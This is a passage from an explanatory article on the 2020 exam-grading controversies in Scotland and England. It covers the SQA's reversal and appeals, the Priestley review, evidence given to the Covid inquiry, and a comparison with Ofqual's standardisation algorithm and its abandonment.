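| Level | 2019 pass rate | 2020 as moderated | 2020 as finally awarded | Rise on 2019 (percentage points) |
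|---|---|---|---|---|
| National 5 | 78.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 10.7 |
| Higher | 74.8% | 78.9% | 89.2% | 14.4 |
| Advanced Higher | 79.4% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 13.7 |

The final figures, which Swinney gave as provisional, were slightly higher than the teachers' estimates because every pupil received the better of the estimate and the moderated grade. At Higher, the gap between the most and least deprived fifths must have been close to the 6 points in the estimates, compared with 16 the year before.

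Under the direction, grades no longer depended on a school's past results, but pupils with lenient teachers had an advantage. The SQA had rejected unmoderated estimates in the spring for this reason. It could not say how large the advantage was because nobody had compared the pupils' work.

After the reversal, schools could tell pupils their estimates immediately, and the SQA sent updated grades to UCAS, the university admissions service, on 19 August. The Scottish Government's *SQA results*, a summary of the decision, set 21 August as the deadline for giving schools the revised results, and new certificates came later.

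Scottish Labour had been pressing for a vote of no confidence in Swinney before the reversal. The vote went ahead on 13 August, two days after the reversal, and the Scottish Parliament rejected the motion by 67 votes to 58.

### The narrower appeals

Swinney's direction also ended the post-certification review. The SQA concluded that it could no longer run any process that might give a grade different from a teacher's estimate. It wrote to Swinney on 13 August proposing a replacement, which he accepted the next day. Under the new scheme, examiners would not look at pupils' work. According to Blair, it allowed appeals on three grounds: an administrative error, discrimination that had affected the estimate, or an error by the SQA in confirming the revised results.

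Pupils who thought their teacher had simply judged them too low were left without a remedy. Schools told Priestley and colleagues that they typically had three or four such cases. The reviewers considered this restriction on appeals unnecessary, and found that it was damaging relations between schools and parents out of proportion to the number of cases. They also thought it inconsistent for the SQA to insist that many estimates were inaccurate while refusing to hear appeals against them.

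The SQA replied that it had no choice under the direction. But Blair describes the direction as requiring the SQA to restore lowered grades, and it is less clear why that ruled out reviewing an estimate the SQA had never changed. The SQA also objected that the reviewers had not considered how many more appeals there would be if the grounds were wider. The original scheme would not have helped most of these pupils either, since it was also closed to anyone who had received the grade their teacher estimated.

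Discrimination appeals had a different weakness, because a pupil who believed that a teacher had discriminated needed the school to agree and to submit the appeal. Head teachers and councils feared that accepting such a claim would expose schools to legal action, which gave them a reason to refuse. The children's commissioner argued that denying pupils a direct appeal breached their right to an effective remedy under the European Convention on Human Rights. The SQA replied that schools had their own legal duty to comply with equality law. But a pupil alleging discrimination was claiming that the school had already breached that duty when its teachers made the estimates.

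## The official reviews and the comparison with England

### The Priestley review

The Scottish Government chose Mark Priestley, a professor at the University of Stirling, to lead an independent review of the 2020 awards. The team of five started work on 17 August, six days after the reversal, and finished on 30 September. Ministers wanted the findings in time to plan for 2021, when the pandemic might disrupt exams again. The remit covered events from the cancellation of exams to the planned appeals, including the effect on pupils and their families. Ministers also asked the team for other ways of grading and moderating that would maintain standards and "deliver public confidence".

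The reviewers interviewed 109 people online, mostly in groups, and read position papers and internal emails. They met each group separately so that teachers could speak without council officials listening, and pupils could speak without their teachers listening. National organisations nominated most of the participants. Priestley and colleagues took care to present people's accounts of the process as perceptions. These sources were good evidence of how people had experienced the process but weaker evidence of how the model had behaved, which the reviewers could not test without the SQA's code and data.

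Their verdict was fairly mild. They found that everyone involved had acted with integrity in an "impossible situation", and that teachers had generally thought the SQA's guidance on estimates clear and useful. But they concluded that different decisions at several points might have "at least partially avoided the controversy", though they acknowledged the benefit of hindsight. Some of those decisions could have been made without hindsight, because by the end of April the directors of education had proposed talks about unusual results and critics had begun to raise the equality problem, which they did repeatedly.

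### What became of the recommendations

The first of the review's nine recommendations was to cancel the National 5 exams in 2021 and rely on teachers' grades, backed by validated assessments. Priestley explained in the review's online edition, *National Qualifications experience 2020*, that schools could not both prepare pupils for exams and collect solid evidence in case the exams were cancelled. Most National 5 candidates stay on at school, so they had less at stake than those taking Highers. Cancelling their exams would also free space and teaching time.

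Swinney cancelled the National 5 exams on 7 October 2020 but planned to hold the Higher and Advanced Higher exams. On 8 December he cancelled those too, because of the state of the pandemic.

The system that replaced exams in 2021 was closer to what the reviewers had wanted. As Blair describes it, teachers based grades on work that pupils had already done, whereas the 2020 estimates could include expected improvement. The SQA reviewed samples of this work from schools and colleges before they submitted their provisional results in June. Teaching unions, head teachers, councils and parents helped to design the system through a steering group, which a representative of young people later joined. The SQA's board still made the final decisions.

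Pupils could also appeal directly to the SQA for the first time, and could challenge the academic judgement behind a grade. The reviewers had asked for direct appeals to be considered. But a pupil alleging unlawful discrimination still needed the school to have admitted it, or an appropriate authority to have established it. Schools that feared legal action therefore still had a reason not to admit discrimination.

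The reviewers also called for an independent study of the 2020 model, with full access to the code and anonymised data. The researchers would test alternative algorithms, compare results for different groups of pupils, and examine how the awards had affected what pupils did next. Publishing the data would let others check the work. Blair's account of the lessons learned from 2020 mentions no such study. Blair writes that the SQA carried out no formal evaluation of its own because Priestley's commission had included much of the reflection an evaluation would have involved. This is a poor reason, since Priestley and colleagues had recommended the study because they could not do that analysis themselves. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how many pupils lost grades because of the displacement rule, the national limits or the movement of whole bands.

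### The SQA's objections

The SQA commented extensively on a draft of the review and thought the final version reflected too few of its points. Blair calls the report "a compendium of the criticisms levelled at SQA" and says that it rarely proposed specific alternatives or considered whether they were practical. Blair overstates the lack of alternatives, because the reviewers had suggested changes to the model's limits, a ban on extreme grade changes and a search for anomalies in June. The complaint about practicality has some merit, particularly regarding talks with councils.

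The SQA also found it odd that the draft had an appendix setting out a "better" statistical method, when the review was "unequivocal" that the SQA should not have moderated grades statistically. The reviewers accepted this comment. But their published recommendations include statistical moderation as a way to find results that depart from past trends, so that people can then examine the evidence behind them. The reviewers objected to using statistics to decide the grade itself.

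The reviewers also wanted teachers and other interested parties to create future arrangements jointly with the SQA. The SQA replied that others could help design a process, but that the law made it responsible for the awards. The reviewers accepted the children's commissioner's view that the lack of direct appeals for pupils was at odds with the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. The SQA rejected this view. It thought the connection was less "linear and straightforward" than the review suggested, though it opened appeals to pupils the following year.

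### Evidence to the Covid inquiry

Swinney, by then First Minister, gave evidence about the grades to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) on 9 October 2025. He said that the SQA ran exams "at arm's length" from government and that he had respected its independence. He could not recall any particular discussions with the SQA about how the model would decide grades, or passing on the warning in Johann Lamont's letter of July 2020. He disagreed when the Inquiry's lawyer, Clair Dobbin, suggested that this made him a "bystander".

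The SQA's independence was a good reason for ministers not to decide grades themselves, but it did not stop them from asking how the SQA would do so. Swinney accepted that asking questions would not have meant dictating the outcome. Ministers also had plenty of opportunities to ask. Blair says that the SQA's chief executive had almost fifty meetings and calls with government officials before results day, and that SQA staff met Swinney on 11 June. Blair does not recall discussing a gap between estimates and awards at that meeting, and thinks it would have been too early to predict one. The SQA could not have known then how many grades would change, but it had received the estimates by 29 May and knew that it would have to moderate some of them.

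On 30 July the SQA told Swinney that it expected to change 26.2% of entries, nearly all downwards. Swinney told the Inquiry that the briefing had also shown rising pass rates in deprived areas and a narrower attainment gap. He still defended the model, saying it had maintained standards, but accepted the Priestley review's findings. He also agreed that statistical modelling had determined some young people's futures, not just that they felt it had.

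The arm's-length relationship also caused a practical problem, because nobody used the government's equality data to check the grades before results day. According to the reviewers' explanation, which Dobbin read out, the SQA thought it could not take the data, while the government feared that analysing the grades itself would look like interference.

In written evidence, Blair defends the model as the best method available without pupils' work to assess. Blair argues that any substitute for a common exam would have given some pupils the wrong grade, and that relying on teachers alone would have meant thousands of people interpreting national standards differently. Blair also says that past results were the only usable data for moderation, and that the SQA did not reconsider using them because the outcome was "not unexpected". That explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody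 could usefully forecast how many grades would change.

Blair also says it was impractical to analyse every centre's estimates against its past results in every course, although the model made this comparison in nearly every case. Blair may mean that staff did no separate analysis alongside the model's. The reviewers thought they should have done one.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has not yet published its conclusions on this evidence. Its seventh report, *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), came out on 19 November 2026. Its report on children and young people is due in the first half of 2027, according to its *Inquiry sets out 2026 schedule* (2026). Tes' *Swinney says he was no ‘bystander’ during Covid exams fiasco* (2025) reported that a new body, Qualifications Scotland, was due to replace the SQA before the end of 2025.

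### Ofqual's model

England had a similar problem with A-levels, the exams that many pupils there take at 18 to enter university. Its exams regulator, Ofqual, also asked teachers for grades and rankings. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), accepting the teachers' grades would have raised the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%, a rise almost the same as the 14-point one in Scotland's estimated pass rate at Higher. Almost all the teachers whom Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Scotland's directors of education had suspected their own teachers of doing the same.

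Ofqual tested several models on earlier years' data and chose one called Direct Centre Performance. The model predicted the spread of grades for each school in each subject, and exam boards then gave those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

| | Scotland | England (A-levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Default grade | Teacher's estimate, if the school and course were within their limits | Grade from the school's predicted spread |
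| School's past results | Set a range for each grade | Predicted the spread of grades |
| Pupils' earlier results | Not used | Adjusted the prediction for the whole group |
| Rank order | Preserved, but not used to decide grades | Decided who got each grade |
| Small classes | Wide ranges, with some exemptions | More weight on teachers' grades |
| Grades lowered | 24% | Nearly 40% |
| Results issued | 4 August | 13 August |
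| Reversal | 11 August | 17 August |

The biggest difference was that the SQA changed teachers' estimates only when they broke a limit, whereas Ofqual's model generally replaced them. Suppose a school's past results point to four As in a class of 20, and the teacher estimates five. In Scotland, all five pupils would keep their As if the school's range went up to five and the course was within its national limits. England's model would award four, so the pupil ranked fifth would get a B. If the teacher had estimated only three As, England's model would have raised the fourth pupil to an A, while Scotland's would have accepted the estimate if three was within the range.

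This helps to explain why England lowered a larger share of grades, nearly 40% of A-level results according to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*. But the comparison exaggerates how much harsher England's model was. A-levels have six passing grades, from A* to E, while Scottish courses have four grades in all, so the same change in a pupil's expected mark is more likely to cross a grade boundary in England. The finer scale also affects the share of final grades within one grade of the teacher's, which was 96.4% in England and 99% in Scotland.

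Scotland's method could also treat schools that had overestimated their pupils equally in different ways, a problem England's mostly avoided. A school whose past results had varied enough to give it a wide range could keep every inflated grade, while one with steadier results lost some. Ofqual regarded removing this kind of inequality as the main purpose of its model, more important than holding down the national totals.

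England's model also addressed another weakness of the Scottish one by using earlier exam results. If a school's 2020 A-level class had done better in its earlier exams than previous classes, the model predicted better grades for it. But this adjustment changed the spread of grades for the whole group, and each pupil's grade still depended on the ranking, so a brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results could be ranked first and still miss the top grade.

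Ofqual relied on rankings because research suggests that people are better at judging which pupils are stronger than at predicting each pupil's grade. Rankings also let the exam boards move one pupil at a time, whereas the SQA moved whole bands and could lower more grades than the limits required. But England's method put great weight on small distinctions. If two pupils were almost equally good and a grade boundary fell between them, the teacher's ranking determined which of them got the higher grade.

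Small classes caused a different problem in each country. Ofqual concluded that no statistical model could reliably predict grades for very small groups, so it gave teachers' grades more weight where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting past and present entries together. This was statistically sensible, but teachers' grades tended to be generous, and independent schools benefited. The SQA applied its limits to more small classes. That treated large and small classes more alike, but made grades in small classes depend on past results that might be a poor guide.

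Ofqual also reported how well its model had predicted the 2019 results. Among schools with at least ten entries in a subject, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested. Ofqual considered this comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. However, the test is lenient, because an applicant can lose a university place over a single grade.

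### England's warnings and reversal

In a note of 24 August, *Exam results 2020*, the senior Cabinet Office official Helen MacNamara (2020) traced the trouble to a letter of 31 March in which the Education Secretary told Ofqual to prioritise resisting grade inflation. Officials already knew that teachers' grades would probably be generous, so many pupils were bound to feel unfairly treated. MacNamara contrasted this approach with the government's generosity elsewhere in the pandemic, such as the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of people who could not work.

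By May, Ofqual had recognised the problem of strong pupils in weak schools, but concluded that correcting it would create unfairness elsewhere. In June Jon Coles, who ran a large group of schools, warned officials that the model mostly ignored teachers' grades. The Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, met Coles on 15 July and then asked Ofqual about the number of downgrades. According to the Department for Education, Ofqual said it could not make the model more flexible, and the conversation turned to appeals. Williamson's questions did not change the model, which complicates the criticism of Swinney. But by the time he asked them, results day was only about a month away and Ofqual had already chosen its model.

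On 31 July Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment, which runs one of the exam boards, told officials that his team had identified strong pupils whom the model would disadvantage, numbering between 400 and 4,000 depending on the method used. He suggested giving their names to universities so that admissions staff could take account of the problem. The government and Ofqual left the problem to appeals, as the SQA had in Scotland. MacNamara considered this the wrong decision. The government then announced that pupils could use mock exam results in appeals, but withdrew the plan, which added to the confusion.

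Pupils in England received their A-level grades on 13 August, nine days after the Scottish results came out and two days after Swinney's reversal. MacNamara described the Scottish episode as a "dress rehearsal" to which the UK government had failed to respond. Schools Week reported that Simon Case, then a senior Downing Street official, later told the Inquiry it was "very frustrating" that the same thing had just happened in Scotland.

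Criticism in England first focused on independent schools, then on strong pupils at weak schools and on results that seemed random. One exam board reported a pupil with an A in further maths but a D in maths, a much easier course. On 17 August the government abandoned the standardised grades for both A-levels and GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16. Under Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Scotland had adopted the same rule six days earlier.

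People came to call Ofqual's model the "mutant algorithm", and Boris Johnson, prime minister in 2020, told the Inquiry in 2025 that it had not worked, according to the BBC. The nickname misleadingly suggests an accident. MacNamara found that officials had known about many of the problems and could have corrected them before results day. Some of the oddest results may have surprised Ofqual, but the treatment of strong pupils in weak schools followed from a choice it had explained in May.

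### The wider debate about algorithms

In March 2021 the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, published a review of the grading models in all four UK nations. It concluded that a technically sound model and good publicity are not enough to win public confidence, and that organisations need to consider public confidence from the moment they decide to use a model. England's experience supports this. Unlike the SQA, Ofqual had consulted the public, but the outcry was just as great. Neither body had fully explained its model in advance. Ofqual first published its *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020) on 7 July, but added the details of standardisation only later. MacNamara dates the first technical account of the algorithm to A-level results day.

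The grades also raised a question under data protection law, which restricted decisions with serious consequences for people if a computer made them without human involvement. In August 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, drew attention to this rule and noted Ofqual's position that it did not apply because teachers and exam board staff took part in the process. Teachers had supplied the rankings, but for most pupils nobody considered whether the calculated grade suited that person. The SQA would have had a stronger defence for the three-quarters of grades that came directly from teachers, though not for those its program changed. Both governments reversed course before any court ruled on the point.

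Researchers who study algorithms distinguish group fairness, which compares results across groups such as rich and poor pupils, from individual fairness, which requires similar people to be treated similarly. Both exam bodies checked mainly for group fairness. Ofqual found no evidence that its process had introduced bias, and the SQA found that the gap between rich and poor areas had not widened. These findings did not rule out unfair treatment of strong pupils at weak schools, because a few thousand such pupils barely affect a national average.

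Teachers' grades were not clearly fairer to individual pupils either. The models could give two equally good pupils different grades because of their schools' past results, and teachers' grades could differ because one pupil had a more generous teacher. To treat such pupils alike, the SQA and Ofqual would have needed work from each pupil, marked to a common standard, which neither had.
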